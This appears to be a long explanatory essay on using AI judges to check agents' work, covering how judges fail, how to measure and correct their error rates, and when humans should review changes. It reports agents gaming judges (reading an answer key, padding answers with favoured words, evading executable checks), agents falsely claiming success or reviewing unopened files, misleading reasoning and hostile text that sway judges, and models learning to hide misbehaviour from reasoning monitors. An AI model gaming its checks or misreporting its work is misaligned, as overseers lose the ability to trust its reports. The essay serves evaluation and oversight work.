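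Here the model was actively looking for a way past the tests, whereas flawed test suites reject good work or accept bad work by accident. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports the same behaviour in a system that rewrites its own prompts to raise its score. Runs that had read the answer key scored 100% on all six test suites, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. In another case, the system learned which words a judge favoured and raised its score by adding a standard preamble full of them to every explanation, although the preamble meant nothing.

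### Text that sways the judge

An agent's log includes its reasoning, which can contain false claims. To measure how much these affect judges, *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the reasoning in 800 runs by web agents and left the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one run, the agent had to book a stay from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged the run a failure. It changed its verdict to success when the reasoning was rewritten to say that the site had confirmed the right date.

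Inventing progress in this way made GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V accept 20 to 30 percentage points more of the failed runs. Just making the reasoning sound more confident added 5 to 10 points. Judges that were better at interpreting images were harder to mislead, but a judge's accuracy on the original runs didn't predict how hard it was to mislead. The nine judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Another model wrote the misleading accounts on purpose, so the results show the effect such text can have but not how often agents produce it.

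Agents make false claims about their work without being asked to. Smyth and colleagues found agents claiming to have reviewed files they never opened, though the researchers had not pressured them to conceal anything. Advani also examined AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps where a database shows what really happened. Agents that explicitly signal when they are done claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. They often read an app's data without changing anything, then reported that the task was complete. Judges took their long sequences of actions as a sign of success.

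*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newer judges. It tested 27 models on 1,019 computer-use runs that people had labelled. The judges' most common error was to accept a failed run that the agent had declared complete, and they relied more on the agent's text than on the screen. On 284 hard cases, mostly runs on which the human labellers had disagreed, the judges averaged 52% accuracy and the best scored below 70%. Their leniency seems to contradict Subramanian's results on web agents, where the judges were too strict, but that may be because those judges saw no screenshots. Newer agents may also write more convincing accounts of their work.

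Text can also be hostile, meaning that it was written to influence the reviewer, such as an instruction in a code comment or on a web page that the agent visited. A judge reads its own instructions and the reviewed material as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction that it should only be examining. The agent may have copied the text without noticing. Evidence-gathering judges are probably more exposed, since they open more files and pages. *Gaming the Judge* lists such attacks among the known weaknesses of AI judges but doesn't measure them. A company can limit the damage by not letting the judge merge code or send messages itself, though hostile text could still cause a wrong verdict.

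### Keeping a second judge out of training

A company can detect reward hacking with a held-out judge, which scores outputs occasionally but never supplies the training reward. Yang and colleagues used Claude as their held-out judge. It cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, but they could afford it because it ran only every 20 steps. If they had stopped training when the science score from Claude peaked, they would have avoided the later decline, but they had no reason to stop based on the training judge's score.

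The held-out judge can only reveal a shortcut that doesn't work on it. Leading models share many of their errors, so a judge from another developer may still miss the shortcut, and Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their panel could have this weakness. A company that uses the held-out judge to choose among hundreds of trained models also selects for that judge's errors, as in the example of the 100 fixes.

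Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a second judge. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the model learned what the rubric required. This measure stopped improving when the panel's score did, and the two had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 within each training run. But this only shows that the measure tracks the panel, so it may miss whatever the panel misses.

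### Changing the judge as the agent adapts

A fixed rubric gives the model the same target at every step. Yang and colleagues therefore removed a random selection of its criteria each time, so that a shortcut earned a reward only some of the time. With about half of the criteria removed, the average late-training score from the held-out judge rose from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the fixed rubric. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the model's answers made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the model was learning to exploit those criteria. Each result comes from a single training run.

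Developers can also repair the rubric before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes, or retrain the judge on its mistakes. Sun and colleagues trained two judges on about 100,000 labelled runs, with a second stage of training that targeted false claims of success. They report that their judges match commercial judges and cost a thirtieth to a sixtieth as much as the leading ones. Wan and colleagues, who offer a competing judge, collected a set of deliberately hard runs. Of the runs in that set that the smaller of Sun and colleagues' judges accepted, 74.2% were correct, compared with 80.3% for a human expert. These tests used fixed collections of runs, so they don't show whether a retrained judge can keep up with an agent that is learning to get past it.

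Another proposal, in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), is to adjust the reward for the judge's known error rates. This should help with random mistakes. But the share of GPT-4o mini's new credit that was wrong rose during training, so a correction based on the starting rate would soon be out of date, and the company would have to keep collecting new labels.

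### Checking what happened

A judge that can see the result itself has less need to rely on the agent's account. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) tested a judge that reads the record of a long-running agent. On a task where the record didn't show the measure of success, the judge's rate of false progress verdicts was 0.44. The rate was zero on another task, where the record did show it. The agent's verdicts on its own work were unreliable on both tasks, with rates of 0.56 and 0.50. The tasks differed in other ways, but in an earlier version of the second test, the judge saw a shortened record and its rate was 0.17, which suggests that the visible evidence mattered.

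Giving the judge the evidence isn't always enough. The judges in *Gaming the Judge* had every screenshot and still accepted claims that the screenshots contradicted. GPT-4o was also misled when it got text descriptions of the screenshots, so misreading images can't be the whole explanation. For the billing bug, it would be safer to have a program count the charges and give the judge the number than to rely on the judge to notice the second charge in a log where the agent says there is only one.

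The agent must also be unable to tamper with the evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested with executable checks and still found ways around some of them. If the billing agent can edit the payments table or the program that reads it, a correct count from the table proves little.

### Hiding the agent's reasoning

Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge stops misleading reasoning from influencing the verdict, but in *Gaming the Judge* it also made judges reject more good work. The share of successful runs they accepted fell by up to about 13 points, probably because it is hard to tell why an agent clicked on something when its explanation is hidden. Warning the judge not to trust the reasoning similarly led it to reject more good work. The warning cut the increase in wrong acceptances from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. *Gaming the Judge* concludes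 that these defences mostly make judges stricter, not better at telling real progress from invented progress. Giving judges extra reasoning time and using repeated votes helped somewhat but still left many wrong acceptances.

Training provides another reason to hide the reasoning from the judge. If the reward depends on the model's reasoning, training pushes the model to write reasoning that looks good. *Gaming the Judge* cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained against a monitor of their reasoning can learn to hide misbehaviour from it. A company can still have a separate monitor read the reasoning, as long as the monitor's verdicts never feed into training.

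METR credits OpenAI with not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its reasoning. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.) METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so visible, because more dangerous behaviour would probably have been visible too. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary testing before release can't rule this out, because an outside evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

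## Measuring a judge and correcting its results

A judge's error rates can change as agents adapt to it, so a company has to measure them on its own agents' recent outputs instead of relying on a published benchmark. To do this, it needs experts to label some of the outputs the judge has already checked. The company can also use these labels to correct the overall success rate it estimates from the judge's verdicts.

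### Collecting expert labels

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 runs a week and the company can afford expert review of 200. It should draw these at random from all 1,000. If the experts checked only the runs the judge accepted, the company would learn how many of those were wrong but not how many good runs the judge had rejected. The experts also shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, because these could influence their own.

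At least two experts should label each run separately before discussing it, so that the company knows how often they disagree. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, used this approach to build MobileJudgeBench, a test of judges for smartphone agents. Nine graduate students labelled 931 runs, with two to four people labelling each run. Pairs of labellers agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and the group settled disagreements by discussion. At ten minutes per review, reviewing each of 200 runs twice would take about 67 hours.

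The company should then calculate the true positive rate and the true negative rate separately for each type of task. The true negative rate is harder to measure when most work is correct. If 160 of the 200 runs are correct, a true positive rate of 0.9 has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but a true negative rate of 0.7 has a margin of about 14 points because it is calculated from only 40 wrong runs. Splitting those 40 runs among four types of task would leave ten for each, which is too few to tell a good judge from a mediocre one.

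It can therefore help to label extra wrong outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with about ten correct and ten wrong outputs, then using the judge's error rates on these to decide how many more of each to label. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct outputs, rejects 70% of wrong ones, and accepts 78% of outputs overall. The paper's rule then gives about one wrong output for every two correct ones, while a random sample would contain about one for every four. The extra wrong outputs could come from changes that developers later reverted, but these may be easier to catch than ordinary mistakes, which would make the judge look better than it is.

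### Why agreement can mislead

Imagine three judges that each check the same 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are correct. All three agree with the experts 90% of the time:

| Judge | Correct outputs accepted (of 900) | Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 870 | 30 | 90% | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| C | 810 | 90 | 90% | 0.59 | 0.80 |

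Judge A accepts everything and is useless. Cohen's kappa exposes this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the experts gave their verdicts independently but still accepted the same shares of outputs. Judge C accepts 82% of the outputs and the experts accept 90%. By chance, both would accept $0.82 \times 0.90 = 73.8\%$ and both would reject $0.18 \times 0.10 = 1.8\%$, so $p_e$ is 75.6%. Since $p_o$ is 90%, kappa is $(0.90 - 0.756)/(1 - 0.756) = 0.59$.

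Kappa also depends on the share of outputs that are correct. If half of the outputs were correct and judge C kept the same two rates, its kappa would rise to 0.80. Youden's J, which is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1, doesn't depend on that share. But judges with very different strengths can have the same J, so the company still needs both rates.

High agreement doesn't even guarantee that a judge will rank agents in the right order. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes/no questions right and marks an agent's answer as correct whenever it matches its own. Agent X answers the same 80 correctly plus 5 of the others, and agent Y answers the same 80 correctly plus 15 of the others. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right, so it gives X 95% and Y 85%, when their true scores are 85% and 95%. Dorner, Nastl and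 Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that such a judge always reverses the ranking on yes/no questions if the agents get right everything that the judge does.

If a judge agrees with experts 90% of the time, the success rate it gives an agent can be up to 10 points too high or too low. Without knowing more about the judge's errors, a company can be sure which of two agents is better only if their measured success rates differ by more than 20 points.

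### Correcting the success rate

Let $p$ again be the share of outputs that are correct, and $t$ and $n$ the judge's true positive and true negative rates. The share that the judge accepts is then $a = pt + (1-p)(1-n)$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{a + n - 1}{t + n - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. If the judge accepts 62% of outputs and its rates are 0.9 and 0.7, the estimate is $(0.62 + 0.7 - 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 - 1) = 53.3\%$, almost 9 points below the raw figure. With these rates, the judge overstates an agent's success when fewer than 75% of its outputs are correct and understates it when more are, as Lee and colleagues point out.

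The formula corrects an average but not individual verdicts. The judge accepted 620 of 1,000 outputs, and the estimate implies that about 480 of those 620 are correct and 140 are wrong. It doesn't show which are which, so an engineer about to merge an accepted billing fix knows no more about that fix than before.

The two rates are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty carries over. If the company judged $N$ outputs, and measured the rates on $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ wrong ones, the standard error of $p$ is approximately

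$$\frac{1}{t+n-1}\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,n(1-n)}{m_0} + \frac{p^2\,t(1-t)}{m_1}}$$

The terms under the square root come from the judged outputs, the true negative rate and the true positive rate. With 1,000 judged outputs and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% margin is about 10 points, so the true success rate could be from 43% to 63%. Judging an unlimited number of outputs would reduce the margin only to 8.7 points, while doubling the number of labels would reduce it to 8 points.

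The formula divides by $t+n-1$, known as Youden's J, so it is unstable for weak judges. If both rates are 0.55, J is 0.1, and a 1-point error in the accepted share becomes a 10-point error in the estimate. The formula can also give impossible results. If a judge with measured rates of $t=0.9$ and $n=0.7$ accepted only 25% of outputs, the estimated success rate would be −8%, most likely because the judge's rates on those outputs differed from the measured ones.

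If the company had experts label 200 random outputs and ignored the judge, its margin would be about 7 points instead of 10. Lee and colleagues show that when a judge's two rates are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the corrected verdicts can improve on the same labels alone. Even at 0.9, the judge helps only if between 17% and 83% of outputs are correct. On a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier test.

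The formula is more useful when the company can measure the judge's two error rates once and apply them for many weeks without new labels. This works even if the agents' success rate changes, as long as the error rates stay the same.

### Combining a few expert labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of fresh labels. The company starts with the experts' result on a random sample and uses the judge to check whether the sample was typical.

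Suppose the experts find that 55% of the 200 sampled outputs are correct. The judge accepts 66% of those 200 but only 61% of the other 800, so the sample was probably a little easier than the rest. The company therefore lowers the experts' figure:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(a_{\text{rest}} - a_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the experts' 55%, and $\lambda$ is a weight that depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track theirs. For a judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.7, $\lambda$ is about 0.5, so the estimate is $55 - 0.5 \times 5 = 52.5\%$. A constant bias in the judge cancels out because it affects both of the judge's figures equally. If the judge is useless, the best weight is zero and the estimate is the experts' figure.

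The margin of error falls from 7 points to about 5.8, as if the company had about 290 labels instead of 200. This improvement is typical. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends using a judge whose scores have a squared correlation of at least 0.4 with human scores. Each label then gives as much precision as about 1.5 labels would without the judge. For small samples, the paper also suggests adding one invented false acceptance and one invented false rejection to the labelled set, so that a judge that happened to make no mistakes on 20 outputs isn't treated as perfect.

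The company can also choose more carefully which outputs the experts see. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends more expert labels for the kinds of work where the judge predicts the experts' ratings poorly. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) advises starting with a simple sample of outputs for humans to rate, organised by the judge's scores, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile.

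### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues asked how many labels any method of this kind could save. The answer depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, each label can do the work of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. They then proved that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the agent succeeds (and at least half the time). Each label is then worth at most two, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels that the company needs.

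For example, an agent might fail on 10 of 100 tasks and a judge might be wrong on 10. In the best case, the judge flags all 10 failures plus 10 good outputs, and each expert label is worth 1.8. If it flags 5 failures and 5 good outputs instead, its agreement is still 90%, but each label is worth only 1.25. The judge makes as many mistakes as there are failures to count, so the experts have about as much work to do either way.

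The proof applies to yes/no scores and to experts who label a random sample. It covers methods that give the right answer on average and treat the judge as a black box. Dorner and colleagues extended it to judges that give probabilities, though only for prediction-powered inference. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, the limit rises from two to four.

In the experiments, the gain stayed below two except when leading models judged much weaker ones, or when a judge rated a slightly weaker model using probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts. The models date from 2024, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a company uses.

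The assumption about accuracy matters most, and it often doesn't hold for today's agents. On MobileJudgeBench, the most accurate judge was right about 90.9% of runs, while the agents succeeded in only 52.8%. At that judge's published error rates, each label used with the judge is worth about three without it. If the agents succeeded 95% of the time and the judge's error rates stayed the same, each label would be worth only about 1.8. So the judge saves fewer labels as agents improve, unless it improves too or checking the work is much easier than doing it.

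*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that reliable rankings require continued sampling of human preferences, because even a very accurate judge can't reproduce all of them. The share of human labels could shrink to zero only with a perfect judge.

### When the agent or the judge changes

To save labels, a company might measure a judge's error rates on one agent and use them to correct another agent's results. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, each method gave a different answer:

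| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction formula, same rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction formula, separate rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's raw verdicts favored the wrong model. Correcting them with the same error rates for both models made the error much larger, and the result still looked statistically certain. The judge was much better at judging Qwen's answers (J of 0.38) than Gemma's (0.09). Prediction-powered inference identified the better model, but its interval did not contain the true lead.

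Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and not sharing rates if the two values clearly differ. Shared rates can still mislead when the values pass this check. On maths questions, the difference in J was not statistically significant, but shared rates gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points when the models were almost exactly tied.

The same problem arises when a company compares a new version of its agent with the old one. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examined 20 such comparisons, using test results as the reference, and found that a judge's errors can differ between versions even if the judge stays the same. Combining several judges cancelled opposing errors on simulated customer-service tasks but left a difference on software tasks.

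It advises regularly running the judge on a fixed set of outputs with known labels. If the judge's verdicts on this set change, perhaps because the developer updated the underlying model, the company should measure the judge's error rates again. The fixed set can't show whether a new version of the agent makes different mistakes, so experts should label outputs from both versions before an important release, preferably on the same tasks.

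### What judge errors do to rankings and training

MobileJudgeBench tests AI judges on 931 runs by four agent models, covering 289 tasks in 68 Android apps. Wang and colleagues combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges, whose accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. A simple judge that saw up to 48 screenshots did about as well as more elaborate designs, or better.

The tasks come from six older benchmarks, which gives 24 combinations of agent and benchmark. Wang and colleagues ranked these by success rate, once with the human labels and once with each judge's verdicts. Judge error moved some combinations by up to 13 places. Three of the judges show how differently errors can affect the results:

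| Judge | True positive rate | True negative rate | Rank correlation with human labels | Average error in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge with Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 85% | 0.97 | 6.4 points |
| SPA-Bench judge with Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 60% | 0.92 | 17.3 points |
| AndroidArena judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67% | 93% | 0.69 | 14.8 points |

The Qwen judge accepted far too many failed runs. Because it did this for most agents, it greatly overstated their success but still ranked them in roughly the right order. The Claude judge was strict, and its false rejections apparently lowered some agents' scores much more than others'.

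Across all 30 judges, a judge's accuracy correlated strongly (0.89) with how well it ranked the agents. Precision (the share of accepted runs that were correct) did not predict ranking quality. These rankings were fairly easy to get right, because the combinations' true success rates ranged from 14% to 89%. Leading agents are often only a few points apart, so the same judges would probably do worse at ranking them.

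Accuracy also predicted which judge would be most useful for training, but the evidence is thinner. Wang and colleagues trained the same small agent with four sources of reward, then measured its success with hard-coded checks:

| Source of reward | Accuracy of the reward | Best success rate on easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded checks | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
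| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% |

The hard-coded checks had an advantage because they were also used to measure the result. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 accepted fewer failed runs, which might explain why the agent trained on its rewards did slightly better. But the two agents tied at 25.9% on the full set of tasks at the end of training. The comparison covers only four rewards in one environment, so it doesn't establish a general rule. In the SeekJudge experiments, an AI judge was a better source of reward than hard-coded checks.

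### Planted errors

A company can measure part of a judge's performance without expert labels by damaging good work and checking whether the judge detects the damage. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) makes a worse copy of a good answer through changes such as cutting off the end, altering numbers, deleting names, and padding it with repeated sentences. The judge then chooses between the original and the copy, once in each order.

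KC tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in four languages. The model preferred the original in 83.5% of its choices in Hindi but only 66.0% in Swahili, where it gave the same verdict in both orders for 48% of the pairs. It chose the padded copy in 10 of 40 cases in Hindi, compared with 3 of 40 in English. These figures are rough because the test used only ten original answers per language, but they show how a company that tested its judge only in English could miss a serious weakness.

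BabelJudge also lists nine errors to plant in an agent's run. For example, a tester can change the value that the agent passes to a tool, insert a call to a tool that doesn't exist, alter a tool's result, or stop the run halfway. KC gives no results for these. For the billing bug, an engineer could start with a fix that has worked for a year, change the upgrade's start date, and see whether the judge rejects the altered fix. Once she has built a set of such changes, she can rerun it with little effort after every update to the judge.

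Planted errors only show how well a judge catches the errors that somebody thought to plant, and these can be easier to spot than real ones. Mohammadi's judge, for example, caught most of the planted early stops but fewer than half of those the agent made itself. A planted change must also make the work worse. If a tester removes an unnecessary step, the agent's run may be just as good, and the judge would be right to accept it. To measure false rejections, the tester must also include undamaged work and let the judge accept or reject each item separately.

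### When experts disagree or can't check the work

All of these methods treat the expert label as correct. When most outputs are correct, even a few label errors can make a good judge's measured true negative rate much too low. Suppose a perfect judge checks 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are correct, and experts mislabel 5% of each kind. The experts will label 140 outputs as wrong, 45 of which are actually correct. Of these 140, the judge rejects only the 95 that really are wrong, so its measured true negative rate is 68% instead of 100%. The correction formula would then change the judge's accurate estimate of the success rate from 90% to 86%, the share of outputs that the experts accepted.

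More experts can reduce this kind of error if their mistakes are independent. But not all disagreement comes from mistakes. Two maintainers may both understand a patch and still disagree about whether it is tidy enough to merge. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that variation among human labels isn't necessarily noise to remove, and compares judges with the whole spread of human answers. By that measure, if six of ten maintainers would merge a patch, a judge that gives it a 60% chance is more accurate than one that is certain either way. A company that keeps only the final label after discussion loses this information, so it should also save the labels experts gave beforehand.

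*EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI models on executives' decisions, warns that a different group of expert evaluators would give different results. Adding newer models also becomes harder as the original experts become unavailable. If others replace them, scores from different years may differ because of the experts as much as the models.

Using a model to fill in missing labels can also distort the measurement of a judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, human experts scored only 15 of the 54 items, and a model labelled the other 39. The model's errors could explain part of the reported drop in the tuned judge's agreement. Such labels can also make a judge look too good if it makes the same mistakes as the labelling model.

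The hardest case is work that experts can't check in the time available, such as a very long proof or a change that affects an entire billing system. Statistical corrections don't help because they need reliable labels for at least some of the outputs. A company can ask experts to check smaller claims within the work, or it can plant errors in older work that it already understands and see whether the judge finds them. Both give useful evidence, but a judge that finds a planted error in a familiar system may still miss a subtle one in an unfamiliar system.

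Sometimes the right label becomes clear later. If the experts can't tell whether a billing fix covers every kind of upgrade, the next month's invoices may show customers who still paid twice, and the company can then correct the label. Other questions, such as whether the code is easy to maintain, may take years to answer.

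## Deciding what a judge may approve without a human

Once a company knows what share of its judge's approvals are wrong, it can decide when a person should also review the work. Having people review every accepted change is expensive, and they miss errors too. A human review is worth paying for only if it is likely enough to prevent a costly mistake.

### When a human review pays for itself

Let $q$ be the probability that a change the judge has accepted is wrong, $c$ the chance that a human reviewer catches the error, $H$ the harm avoided by catching it, and $R$ the cost of the review. The review pays for itself when

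$$q \times c \times H > R, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{R}{c \times H}$$

If a review costs $50, an error costs $2,000 and reviewers catch half of all errors, then reviewing a wrong change saves $1,000 on average. Human review is therefore worth its cost when the probability that a change is wrong is above 50/1,000, or 5%.

Take the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 800 of them correct, which a judge checks either alone or after a set of tests:

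| How the company accepts changes | Accepted | Wrong | Cost of reviewing all accepted changes | Harm that reviewers prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 780 | 60 (7.7%) | $39,000 | $60,000 |
| Tests, then judge, with independent errors | 702 | 18 (2.6%) | $35,100 | $18,000 |
| Tests, then judge, if both miss the same wrong changes | 744 | 60 (8.1%) | $37,200 | $60,000 |

If the tests and the judge make independent errors, reviewing the accepted changes costs about twice what it saves. But if the tests and the judge both miss the same errors, the company should keep its reviewers.

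The catch rate has to be the share of the judge's missed errors that reviewers catch, and these errors may be harder for people to spot too. If reviewers catch only 20% of them, the threshold rises to 12.5%. Under this formula, oddly, the judge may approve more changes alone when people review less carefully. A company whose reviewers miss most of these errors could instead give them fewer changes to review and more time for each.

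Waiting for a review delays work. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first review across its internal projects was often measured in hours. The harm from an error depends on how soon somebody would notice it without a review. A broken button does little harm if an engineer can fix it within the hour, while a billing error may continue for months.

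### Why the judge's confidence isn't enough

We can estimate the chance of an error from the judge's own confidence only if the judge is calibrated, meaning that about 97% of the changes it rates at 97% are correct. If a calibrated judge is 97% confident in a change, the chance of an error is about 3%, which is below the threshold.

Suppose experts check 200 changes that the judge rated about 97% likely to be correct, and find 16 of them wrong. The error rate is about 8%, so a person should review such changes. The company can still use the judge's ratings if it treats 97% as 92%. This correction needs regular rechecking, as do the judge's error rates.

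Rare but severe harms are harder to rule out. Say a faulty change could charge every customer twice and cost the company $10 million. With the same review cost and catch rate, the threshold falls to 1 in 100,000. If experts checked 1,000 accepted changes and found no error of this kind, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the threshold. To show that the rate is low enough, they would have to check about 300,000 changes and find no such error.

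The formula also treats one loss of $10 million as equal to 5,000 losses of $2,000, although the single loss might bankrupt the company. For severe harms, a fixed rule is therefore safer than an estimated probability. For example, a person could review every change to the payment code, whatever score the judge gives it.

### Routing a change

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a large system that approves some code changes without a human and sends the rest to reviewers.

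The first step is to classify the change by the damage it could do. RADAR excludes open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting rules, among other things. A machine-learning model then ranks the rest by how likely they are to cause a production incident. Only the least risky 5% of human-written changes qualify by default. For AI-written changes, the usual limit is 20%, or 50% for approved types of task with a good safety record. To qualify at all, a type of task must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days. At a company with similar rules, the billing fix would probably go straight to a person.

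The executable checks run next, because there is no point in having a judge read a change that fails its tests. For example, if an agent only rewords an invoice email, a program can confirm that the invoice amounts are unchanged.

RADAR's judge then reads what is left. It checks whether each part of a change fits a safe category, such as removing unused code, and looks for risk signals, such as logic errors and security holes. The judge accepts the change only if every part is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes scored 8 turn out to be wrong, so readers can't convert this cutoff into an error probability.

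If a change passes every stage, the system approves it. Otherwise, the system sends it to a human reviewer, ideally with the failed check or the suspicious line. RADAR waits before merging approved AI-written changes so that a person can still reject them. It also caps how many changes each type of task can merge per day, which limits the damage a faulty type of task can do before somebody notices.

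A strict judge can fill the reviewers' queue again with good work, as Claude Opus 5.5 would at the rates Subramanian measured.

The last step is to audit a random sample of the approved changes, because reverts and customer complaints miss many errors. Suppose the judge approves 600 changes a week and reviewers audit 30 of them, at a cost of $1,500. After ten weeks they have checked 300 changes and found 6 wrong, or 2%. But if they catch only half the errors, the real rate is about 4%, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.5% to 9%, so the company still can't be sure the rate is below the 5% threshold. Auditors should therefore work more thoroughly than ordinary reviewers, for example by running each change themselves. Adams and colleagues describe how Meta tracks reverts and incidents but don't describe a random audit.

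### What the operators report

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. In Meta's own measurements, RADAR-reviewed changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the rate of production incidents. This comparison is not a fair test of the judge, because RADAR selects low-risk changes to review, and much of the difference could come from that selection. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, even before review.

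Experts at Meta examined all the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. But Adams and colleagues don't say how many incidents there were or how the experts decided.

Meta also relaxed one of its risk limits, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say safety didn't suffer, but their figures combine all reviewed changes, so they don't show whether the newly eligible ones caused more problems. The time savings are also unclear. The reported reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change is impossible, since a time can't fall by more than 100%. The median time in review fell by 35%.

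Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced a product that comments on pull requests but leaves approval to people. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, try to confirm each one, and rank them by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25, up to half of the $50 assumed above for a human review. Anthropic reports that the share of its own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. In one case, the product flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer later said they wouldn't have caught it.

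These results come from the company that sells the product and don't include how many bugs the product missed. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) similarly reports that the average time to merge fell by 58% after OpenHands introduced its own review bot. Faster merging could mean that reviewers had less to do or that they checked less.

### Useful comments and false alarms

A comment from an AI reviewer also costs time, because someone has to check whether it is right. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI's code reviewer weighs this. A comment is worth making if

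$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{saving} > \text{cost of checking} + P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

Suppose a real bug would cost $200, checking a comment costs $10, and a false alarm costs another $20 in lost time and trust. A comment about such a bug is worth making if it has at least a 14% chance of being right. A comment that saves $5 by catching a typo isn't worth making even if it is certainly right, because checking it costs $10.

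OpenAI therefore accepted that its reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. This makes sense for an assistant, because people ignore a noisy one. But a reviewer that comments only when its confidence is fairly high will leave some suspected problems unreported, and a company that treats silence as approval would let those changes through. Trębacz and colleagues warn against this kind of overreliance.

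Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments. The figure was 46% for pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and 53% for human-written ones. The reviewer and the agent are the same underlying model, so the lower figure could mean that the model is worse at judging its own code, or that people put less effort into code they didn't write.

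If an author changes code after a review comment, that doesn't prove the comment was right, because authors may follow wrong suggestions. They may also ignore right ones when the bug is minor. Anthropic reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of its product's findings as incorrect, but an engineer who ignores a wrong finding may not bother to mark it. OpenHands defines its bot's precision as the share of its suggestions that authors adopted, and counts a pull request without suggestions as perfect, so a bot that never made a suggestion would score 100%. It defines recall as the share of adopted suggestions that came from the bot, which leaves out bugs that neither the bot nor a person noticed.

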